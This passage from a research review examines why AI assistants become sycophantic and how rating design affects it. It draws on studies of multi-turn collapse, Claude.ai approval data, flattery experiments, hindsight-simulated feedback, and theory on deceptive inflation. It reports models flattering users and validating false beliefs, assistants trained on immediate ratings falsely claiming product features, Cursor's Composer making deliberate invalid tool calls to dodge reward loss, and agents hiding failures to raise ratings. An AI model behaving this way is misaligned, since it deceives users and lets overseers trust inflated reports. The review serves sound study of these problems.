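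The two medical rates measure different events. The multi-turn rate counts only trials in which the model first answered correctly and then changed its answer, while the single-turn rate counts wrong first answers. Ping and colleagues note that an earlier study, SycEval, found more sycophancy in the single-turn format.

SPINE's collapse rates are cumulative, so they can't fall. A better measure is the share of surviving conversations that collapse in each five-turn period. For GPT-5.6 Terra on the false assumptions, Tang and colleagues' figures give a rate of 27% for turns 6 to 10, then 15%, 11% and 17% for the next three periods. The other three commercial models also collapsed at a lower rate after turn 10. The remaining questions are probably the ones each model is surest about, so the lower rates don't mean that pressure stops working. But they give no sign that models collapse faster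 as a conversation gets longer.

How the simulated user challenges the model also affects the result. DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate by turn 5 fell from 50% with adaptive challenges to 20% with fixed scripts.

Long conversations may encourage sycophancy partly because the model learns more about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed different material before a question and measured inappropriate agreement in 14 models. A long exchange about science and mathematics lowered it by 1.5 percentage points, while conversations that revealed a user's personality raised it by about 2. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised it by 7. The effect appeared without any change in training, though different ratings might train a model to resist it.

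Even if failures become more common late in conversations, that doesn't show that rating single replies caused them. When an assistant gives a correct answer and abandons it three turns later, a rater who sees the last reply with its history can see the correct answer, the pressure and the reversal. The model may instead lack practice. If the training prompts rarely include long arguments, it seldom gets a chance to learn how to handle one, whatever the rating format.

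The difference between SPINE's two sets of questions gives some support for this. Tang and colleagues suggest that the models resist stereotypes better than they stick to facts because safety training explicitly penalizes endorsing stereotypes, while no similar training teaches a model to stick to a fact when a user keeps objecting. They didn't test this explanation.

Instructions can also reduce sycophancy without new ratings. In FIGS, telling the assistants to put accuracy first cut their sycophancy rates by 24 to 57 percentage points, but it also made some of them cold. In a separate set of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored or mishandled what users had shared about themselves 42% of the time, up from 5.5%. A training penalty for agreement could also make assistants cold if its detector classifies sympathy as agreement.

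The window explanation is more plausible for faults that do their harm later, as with the café owner's savings. The next section covers experiments on how flattery affects people afterward, which give more direct evidence about this explanation than where a failure appears in a transcript.

### What would a controlled comparison look like?

A controlled comparison would start with one model and one set of conversations in which some users are right and others are wrong. One group of raters would judge single replies, each shown with the conversation before it, and a similar group with the same instructions would judge complete conversations. Researchers would train one copy of the model on each set of ratings, using the same algorithm and the same amount of rater time. They would then count undeserved agreement at every reply in new conversations and also check for coldness. A third copy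 could learn from ratings of single replies by people who had read the whole conversation. This would show whether any improvement from rating complete conversations came from what the raters saw or from how training divided credit among the replies.

The training experiments in the previous section have some of these features, but they measured which teaching an AI judge preferred and how well assistants helped with writing, rather than sycophancy. Experiments with models trained on hindsight feedback come closer, and a later section reports those models' sycophancy scores.

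In SPINE, Tang and colleagues tested three versions of the open model Olmo 3, including one with no post-training. Comparing them could have shown how much post-training of any kind contributes to sycophancy, but the version without it often just repeated itself. Its replies counted as holding firm whenever they still contained the correct position, so the researchers left it out of their further analysis.

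Researchers could run a cheaper study without training a model. They would show raters pairs of replies, one agreeing with a false belief and one correcting it, vary how much of the following conversation is visible, and calculate B for each window. Detecting a drop from 55% to 50% in how often raters choose agreement would take about 1,600 independent judgments per window, by the usual statistical standards. The follow-up messages would have to come from real users or realistic simulations, because an overly cooperative simulated user might never reveal the harm flattery does. If B falls as the window widens, the size of the drop measures how much of the raters' preference for agreement comes from judging too early.

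## Do people approve of AI behavior that later harms them?

If raters reward flattery because they judge it too early, people should approve of some AI replies that later harm them. The largest test of this used conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations, and the researchers saw only statistics and summaries of groups of similar conversations. The models looked for three kinds of distortion.

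| Kind | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI validates a questionable belief or leaves a misperception unchallenged | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks the AI for moral verdicts, such as whether they are a good person | The user hands over moral judgment systematically |
| Action distortion | The user regularly asks the AI what to do about significant matters | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

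These labels describe the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or does afterward. Of the three kinds, severe reality distortion was the most common, appearing in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Reality distortion usually came from sycophancy, where the AI endorsed what the user already believed, and seldom from the AI inventing facts.

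The approval figures come from a separate dataset. The researchers classified 563,612 Claude.ai conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had given a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. That share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, for all three kinds of distortion. The pattern was similar across subject areas.

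Timing may explain part of the gap. The monthly approval rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and potentially harmful conversations became more common over the same period. A disproportionate share of them therefore came from months when users gave higher ratings overall, which could raise their approval rate by up to about four points. The comparison with the overall average doesn't correct for this. People who click the rating buttons also aren't typical users, and none of them saw an alternative reply. Still, the ratings show no sign that users disliked these conversations.

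### Harms that users notice and harms they don't

Occasionally, a transcript showed that the harm had actually happened. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. A typical comment was "it wasn't me." Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and some of them ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of the users who adopted these theories expressed no regret and kept believing them.

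Approval was well below the baseline when the transcript showed that users had acted or made moral judgments against their own values, but above it when the transcript showed that they had come to believe something false.

The lower approval from users who acted against their values partly reflects the method. Such users are identified mainly by what they say, and a person who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The high approval from users who had adopted false beliefs is more informative. Users can't mark a reply down for a falsehood they now believe, and may even reward the reply for telling them what they take to be the truth.

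Showing these users more of the conversation wouldn't have helped, because they had taken part in all of it. Waiting helps only if events expose the mistake. The café owner will eventually learn that the shop sells 120 cups a day instead of 300. But if an AI has convinced someone that the neighbors are spying on them, that person may never get such a clear correction, and may take each new coincidence as further proof.

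Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only when a user expressed it in the same conversation. A user who sent a message, lost a friend over it and never told Claude would count as satisfied.

### Experiments on flattering advice

The Claude data can't show what the same people would have done after different advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people in total. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405.

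In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Participants read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. In the added experiment, 801 people imagined the same disputes as in the first, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written the reply.

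The table shows how people who got the flattering version differed from those who got the critical one.

| | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +15% | +9% |

The measure of willingness to repair combined answers to three questions: whether the person should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. In the live chat, willingness to repair dropped by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

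People also trusted the flattering AI more. In the first two experiments, they rated it 6–8% higher for competence and 6–9% higher for integrity, and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't significantly weaken its effect on their judgment.

The experiments compared a flattering adviser with a critical one and had no neutral adviser, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologize. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

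The live chat is weaker evidence of harm than the imagined disputes. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody checked who had been right. Some participants probably had little to apologize for, and could reasonably give a low rating to an AI that insisted they had behaved badly. In the imagined disputes, the forum had already judged the person to be at fault. In all three experiments, though, people reported their intentions within minutes of reading the advice. The researchers didn't follow up to see whether the relationships suffered, or whether participants still thought the advice was good.

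### Does approval last for a month?

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) collected ratings over a longer period in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the AI's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly *relationship-seeking*. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and shows a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of the AI and a type of conversation, either personal or political.

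After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold. But people still rated the warm versions more engaging after a month, so later ratings would have reduced the reward for this behavior without reversing it.

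Conversations with the relationship-seeking versions left people in a slightly better mood, by 2.5 points on average, but this gain also shrank over the month. At the end, the researchers found no effect on either of two health measures, one combining depression, anxiety and general well-being, and the other combining loneliness and social connection. The estimates were precise enough to rule out anything but a small effect.

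Meanwhile, people with a relationship-seeking AI became more attached, reporting more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in the future. In the whole sample, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible early sign of dependency. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking AI instead of a cold one.

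The trial's results suggest that people can like a relationship-seeking AI, and want more of it, without getting any lasting benefit. The trial didn't find that such an AI made people less healthy. Discussing personal matters rather than politics left people with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the politics group had improved and the personal group hadn't changed. People weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, so that comparison is weaker, but it suggests a missed benefit more than direct harm.

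### Changing whom people turn to

A month of conversation can also change whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study conducted with OpenAI. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could choose both.

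| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Preferences barely changed among people who discussed impersonal topics, so the shift seems to come from what people talked about, not just from using ChatGPT more. People who received more validation of their feelings were also more likely to choose AI afterward, although the researchers didn't randomize the amount of validation.

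The analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because many dropped out or missed tasks and surveys. It measures what people said they would do, and nobody tracked whether they talked to their friends less. A shift toward AI isn't necessarily harmful, and could be good for someone who has nobody else to talk to.

*Living with AI Companions*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), covers a longer period but offers weaker evidence. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. People who still used the chatbots intensively, sought companionship from them or confided in them tended to spend less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others tended to have lower well-being.

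The study was observational, so isolation may have led people to the chatbots instead of the other way around. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell. The link through in-person contact was also tiny, since an increase of one standard deviation in chatbot use went with a drop of only about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being.

Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. Most of the missing participants had left the recruitment platform and couldn't be contacted. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences statistically, but the adjustment can't account for differences they didn't measure. A quarter of those who returned had stopped using the chatbots.

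### Do people knowingly choose to defer or be comforted?

High ratings may just mean that people got what they wanted. In the Claude conversations with moderate or severe value judgment distortion, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves. Sharma and colleagues accept that the approval they found could reflect a robust human desire to defer, and they say that deferring isn't harmful in itself. If someone asks an AI to write a difficult message, reads it and finds that it expresses what they meant, that isn't harm by the researchers' definition.

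Laboratory experiments by Shi and colleagues give this reading some support. People recalled an emotional experience, chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger, and were randomly assigned to one or the other. The AI got higher ratings than the strangers for empathy and enjoyment only among people who had chosen it. A separate AI judge rated its replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so people's ratings seem to depend partly on whether they got the partner they asked for. Those who chose the AI had a sensible reason, since they expected it to be much less judgmental than a person, though not more supportive.

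However, preferences can change after very little contact. After one five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The effect appeared even among people who had originally wanted a human. Participants may simply have learned from the experience, since the AI was more supportive than they had expected and the strangers were less supportive than expected. Either way, a high rating after a month of use may partly reflect a preference that the AI helped to create.

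The idea that people deliberately choose AI behavior that later harms them is most plausible when they seek comfort or delegate decisions, because they can know that they are doing so. It is less plausible for flattery presented as honest advice. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the flattering AI as objective, fair or honest about as often as the critical one. They may have enjoyed the agreement, but many didn't seem to realize they were being flattered. Deliberate choice is hardly plausible at all for users who have adopted a false belief, since they think they have learned the truth.

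A second round of ratings in the live-chat experiment could help separate these readings. At the end, after collecting the ratings, the researchers told every participant whether the AI had been set up to agree or disagree with them. If they had then asked for the ratings again, people who knowingly wanted support should have given similar scores, while people who thought they were getting an impartial opinion should have lowered theirs.

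### Does this approval reach the model?

These studies measure what people approve of and how AI affects them. They don't show that training on such ratings caused the behavior. For the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed the AI to flatter people. For the imagined disputes, they used flattering replies that GPT-4o had given to the original posts, but didn't investigate what in its training had led to them. Kirk and colleagues produced the warmth by altering the model's internal activity. The Claude data contain harmful conversations and high ratings, but don't show that training on such ratings led to those conversations. The closest case is the GPT-4o update described in the previous section, but adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training was only one of several changes.

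Sharma and colleagues checked one step in this process by testing a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) built to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit one of the three distortions from an assistant, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each. The preference model then picked the reply it scored highest from increasingly large sets of these replies.

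Larger sets did not make harmful choices much more or less common. The preference model favored these replies less than the raw thumbs data would suggest, but it didn't reliably reject them. The equations in the first section imply that a behavior with no reward advantage tends to stay about as common as it was before reinforcement learning. If this result holds for real conversations, training against this preference model wouldn't fix the problem or make it much worse.

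The test relies on an AI grader to decide which replies were harmful, and some of its decisions are debatable. In one example, a user with a report due hasn't eaten by early afternoon, can't think straight and asks the AI to "just decide for me." One reply tells the user to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other also suggests eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation better and asks what sounds doable. The grader counted the first reply as harmful and the second as safe. The preference model favored the first, scoring it 0.84 and the second −0.14, and many tired, hungry people would probably prefer the first too.

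## Does showing raters the consequences improve their feedback?

The café owner has no reason to mark down the hopeful sales forecast until the real sales figures arrive. Developers could wait nine months before asking for a rating, but by then the owner has lost the money. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose a way to get the benefit of waiting without the wait. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses a model to simulate what happens after a user acts on the AI's advice. The rater sees this outcome before giving a judgment. (A 2024 workshop version of *RLHS* spoke of simply delaying human feedback.)

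### Why predictions can mislead a rater

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and an AI sales assistant says that a certain model has it. A rater who judges the conversation right away has to guess whether the shopper will be happy with the purchase. That guess depends on what the assistant said, so saying the model has 8K improves the rating even if it's false.

Now suppose a simulator works out what the shopper gets, without using the conversation as input. The assistant's words can still affect which television the shopper buys, but not whether the simulated television has 8K.

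Liang and colleagues express this difference with two quantities:

foresight value = average of U over the situations the rater thinks likely after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U over the situations the simulator generates

Here U is the user's utility, the total reward from everything that happens after the conversation, with later rewards discounted. The conversation influences the foresight value through the rater's beliefs. It does not influence the hindsight value in this way if the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

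The researchers also prove a result about how far ahead a rater needs to see. Take two attempts, A and B, that start from the same situation, and let D be the true difference in utility between them. If the rater sees N steps of what follows each one, the chance that the rater prefers A lies between

1 / (1 + e^(−c(D − ε))) and 1 / (1 + e^(−c(D + ε)))

where ε = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

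The constant c measures how consistently the rater picks the better attempt, γ is the discount factor, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. As N grows, ε shrinks toward zero, and the rater's choices approach those of someone who can see the whole future.

The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the rater sees the real outcomes. It accounts only for the error from cutting the future short. The researchers also say that the method works when the AI's own model simulates the outcomes, but the theorem's bound has no term for a simulator's mistakes, so that claim depends on the argument about independence and on experiments.

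### Shopping for a television

The main experiment uses an invented online marketplace. The shopper chooses from three products in one of ten categories, such as televisions or laptops. Each product has a price and eight features, and the assistant's data list every feature as present, absent or unspecified. The shopper can't see the features and has to ask about them.

The shopper has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price. After talking to the assistant, the shopper buys one of the products or leaves. The shopper then compares the service at two stores and picks the better one. For training with hindsight, the shopper learns whether the purchase meets the requirement before making this choice. For ordinary training, the shopper chooses without learning this.

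The researchers scored each decision separately from the ratings:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

If two televisions have 8K, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores about 0.77.

In one test, the shopper needed a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three had it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said that two did, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. A shopper who believes the false claim and buys one of those two televisions scores −1, while a shopper who leaves without buying scores 0.

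The table shows results for Llama-2-7B. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and the rater. It also simulated the outcomes in every row except the last. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, unlike DPO. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
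| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

After PPO training on immediate ratings, the assistant got nearly perfect ratings for terrible advice. Its average utility was −0.71, and since no decision scores below −1, at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility when the assistant recommended restaurants or online courses, and training on hindsight ratings improved utility there too.

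The hindsight scores are still fairly low. A shopper who always leaves without buying scores 0, and perfect advice would score around 0.7 if each feature is equally likely to be present, absent or unspecified. In that case, at least one of three products has the required feature about 70% of the time.

These results are good evidence that AIs learn to give misleading advice because of how little raters are shown. The task and the rating model stayed the same, and the important change was whether the rater learned the outcome. But this rater approved of false claims because it couldn't check them, not because it favored flattery, so the results don't show whether learning the outcome would correct a rater that does.

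### What 200 people thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each person got one of ten shopping scenarios and one of the two assistants. They asked the assistant about the required feature or the price, decided what, if anything, to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

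| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were practically the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. Once people knew the outcome, they rated the other assistant more than a point lower. The experiments on flattering advice in the previous section did not collect this kind of second rating. Immediate ratings were correlated with true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other assistant.

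The study's results are less reliable than you might expect from 200 participants. The researchers scripted the assistants' replies in advance, so the results depend on ten scenarios and two sets of replies. The statistical tests treated all 200 people as independent, although people in the same scenario could read the same replies. The purchases were also imaginary, and the typical participant finished in about five minutes.

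A separate study checked whether the AI rater resembled people. For each of ten scenarios, 30 people chose between two stores, and the majority agreed with the AI every time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 69%. The AI's purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

### Did the honesty carry over?

The researchers also gave the shopping assistants tests unrelated to shopping. These address the first section's question of whether a habit learned under one kind of rating spreads to other situations.

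| Test of Llama-3-8B | Before training | Immediate ratings | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hallucination tasks (TrustLLM) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Spotting false answers to questions (HaluEval) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Sycophancy, lower is better | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusing to give out private information | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The hindsight version also did better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods. None of these tests involved products or customers, so training on shopping seems to have affected more than how the model described products. The improvement in refusing to reveal private information is especially hard to explain as something specific to shopping.

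Hindsight training had a much smaller effect on sycophancy. The test measures how far the model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, and hindsight training reduced this shift by only 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers report no margin of error. On this evidence, showing raters the consequences greatly reduced false claims about products but hardly changed the model's tendency to follow a user's opinions.

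Liang and colleagues published the work at a conference in July 2026, but no other group appears to have replicated it. The models they trained were small and already old by then. Newer models may start out more honest about product features, and nobody has shown that immediate ratings would reduce their honesty as much.

### When the simulated outcome is wrong or incomplete

Random errors by the simulator do less damage than one might expect. Suppose no television in the store has 8K. An honest answer scores 0, because the shopper leaves. A rater who believes a false claim scores it 1. If the rater instead sees a simulated outcome that is wrong with probability e, the false claim scores on average

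e × 1 + (1 − e) × (−1) = 2e − 1

Lying benefits the AI only if the simulator is wrong more than half the time. This fits the last row of the training table, where a less accurate simulator still produced positive utility.

Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the simulator always gives expensive televisions 8K, e is 1 for those televisions, and training rewards false claims about them. The correct answer to the shopping task is in a product list, but there is no such record of a new café's future sales. If the simulator were too optimistic about cafés, training would reward the assistant for accepting 300 cups a day. If the developer also gave the simulator the assistant's sales forecast, the assistant's words would again influence the simulated outcome.

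The simulator must also predict what the user will do with the advice. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested models that played students with a particular misconception. The simulated students responded almost the same way whether or not the feedback addressed their misconception, and tended to drop the mistaken belief and solve the problem again. A simulated café owner who did this might correct the forecast before investing, so the rater would never see the harm. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) partly addresses this problem by comparing simulated conversations with a real one and using the differences to revise the description of the user, though this requires a record of how the real person behaved.

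Showing raters an accurate outcome can still leave out something important. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a shopper wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two of the three dishwashers have them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentions only the $950 one, and the shopper buys it. Under the main version of the method, the shopper then learns only about the dishwasher they bought. Its racks do adjust, so the shopper has no reason to complain. Showing the details of all three dishwashers would expose the omission.

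Shoppers who buy nothing can have the same problem. In the human study, these shoppers received no new information before the second rating. A cautious assistant could talk people out of good purchases, and they wouldn't find out what they had missed.

The theorem is less reassuring than it seems when harm takes years to appear. Suppose each step is a day and γ is 0.99. A rater who sees a year of consequences misses at most about 2.5% of the largest possible difference in utility, but only because later harms are discounted so heavily that one five years away counts for about a hundred-millionth of the same harm today. If γ is 0.999, that harm keeps about 16% of its weight, but the rater can miss up to 69% of the largest possible difference. A developer who cares about distant harms therefore has to simulate the distant future, where the simulator is probably least reliable.

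### Learning from what really happened

A developer can avoid the simulator's errors by using real outcomes. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does this when outcomes arrive quickly. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training an autocomplete model on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar method for Composer, a model that edits code for the user. Feedback on an edit usually arrives within an hour. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours.

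In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Jackson and colleagues prefer real users because simulated ones always introduce some error. But data from real users shows only what followed the reply each user received, while a simulator can test several replies in the same situation. An edit can also stay in the code because nobody has noticed a bug in it.

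Composer learned to exploit its reward even with real feedback. Cursor at first discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This flaw in the reward encouraged too many questions, whereas judging replies too soon discouraged useful ones in the cases from earlier sections. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

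Whether people come back in a week or two is harder to use as a reward, because it depends on much more than one reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) looked for an immediate signal that could stand in for it and chose heart reactions. Each increase of 10 percentage points in a new user's rate of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active between days 8 and 14.

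They then trained a model to earn more hearts. The version with the strongest training earned 28% more hearts in an A/B test, but its helpfulness score dropped by 16%. Because users often give a heart when a conversation ends, the model also began saying goodbye too early. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Hearts had predicted retention before the training, but the A/B test counted hearts rather than retention, so it can't show whether the extra hearts led more users to return.

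Another Meta team used later behavior to check its models instead of training on it directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that were trained mainly on annotators' choices between single replies. The team then compared each new version with the old one on real users for seven days, and seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement. With the other version, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, even though a reward model scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time on prompts from users.

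A week of real use thus exposed a mistake that the reward model had missed. But unlike simulated hindsight, one engagement figure for a whole version can't show which replies were at fault. It also doesn't measure whether users benefit. In the month-long trial in the previous section, some people came to want the AI more while liking it less, and a retention measure could count them as successes. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was improving how it measures ChatGPT's long-term usefulness.

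For agents, real consequences can be available right after each step. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescores a recorded step with its actual result visible. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) has the agent predict whether an action will succeed, then adjusts training based on whether the outcome matched the prediction. Both methods use what happened in the task rather than a person's later opinion of it.

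Developers could also ask people how the advice turned out. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a UK AI Security Institute study of 2,302 British adults. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later, so collecting ratings after a delay is practical, at least with paid participants. Among those who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice.

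On a five-point scale, people who had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher than people who hadn't. This is weak evidence that the advice was good, because the difference was just as large in the control group. Discussing a personal problem also produced no lasting gain in well-being compared with chatting about hobbies. People who follow advice may simply be more willing to make changes, or more likely to report that things improved.

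Luettgau and colleagues used the survey answers for research, not to train a model. A developer who wanted to train on such answers would need to give different advice to randomly chosen groups of similar users and compare how the groups fared, because a satisfied user can't know how other advice would have turned out.

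## What does training reward when part of the behavior is hidden?

A rater who sees only the outcome has to guess what the AI did to reach it. Given only the finished café plan, for example, the rater has to guess whether its rent figure is up to date. Two behaviors that look the same to the rater get the same reward, as the first section showed, and the size of that reward depends on the rater's guess. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out how this affects training.

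### Scoring what the rater believes

In their model, the rater sees an observation of each attempt, such as a log or a closing report. The rater forms a belief about what happened and scores the attempt based on that belief.

true return G = the value of what the AI actually did

observed return G_obs = the average of G over everything the rater thinks may have happened

overestimation = G_obs − G, or zero if that is negative

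underestimation = G − G_obs, or zero if that is negative

In the model, the rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with observed returns as the scores. If the same behavior always produces the same observation and the developer has unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns the observed return up to a constant and favors the policy with the highest average observed return. Real people don't calculate averages this carefully, so the researchers consider the model optimistic.

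Their main theorem compares the policy that training favors with the truly best policy. If neither is optimal by the other's standard, the favored policy must show at least one of two faults:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates it more on average, and its observed return is higher.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates it less on average, and its true return is lower.

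The proof is short. For any single attempt, either the overestimation or the underestimation is zero, so subtracting one from the other gives G_obs − G. Averaging over all of a policy's attempts gives

average overestimation − average underestimation = average observed return − average true return

The favored policy has a higher observed return and a lower true return than the best policy, so the right side of the equation is larger for it. The left side must be larger too, so the favored policy must have more overestimation than the best policy, less underestimation, or both.

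*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a lower bound on the rater's error. For a worse policy to win, the error must shift in its favor by at least as much as the true return falls. A small misjudgment can therefore be enough for a slightly worse policy to win, but not for a much worse one.

### Two examples with numbers

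The numbers in these examples are illustrative. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time. The agent can report the result or stay silent, and the rater takes silence to mean a 90% chance of success.

| | Always reports | Always silent | Silent only after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Observed return | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
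| Average overestimation | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Average underestimation | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |

An agent that doesn't report its results gets an average rating of 0.9 instead of 0.7 for the same work. The rater overestimates each failure by 0.9 and underestimates each success by 0.1. An agent that reports its successes and hides its failures gets an even higher average rating.

Silence already fits the definition of deceptive inflation here, but the theorem doesn't apply yet because all three policies are equally good. Now suppose a hidden failure lowers the true return by another 0.1, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Constant silence is then worse than reporting, with a true return of 0.67 compared with 0.7. Its observed return is still 0.89, even if the rater accounts for the extra loss.

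In the second example, the task always succeeds, but the rater still assumes a 90% chance of success when the agent is silent. The agent can also supply an unnecessary proof, with a penalty of 0.05.

| | Silence | Needless proof |
|---|---|---|
| True return | 1 | 0.95 |
| Observed return | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Average overestimation | 0 | 0 |
| Average underestimation | 0.1 | 0 |

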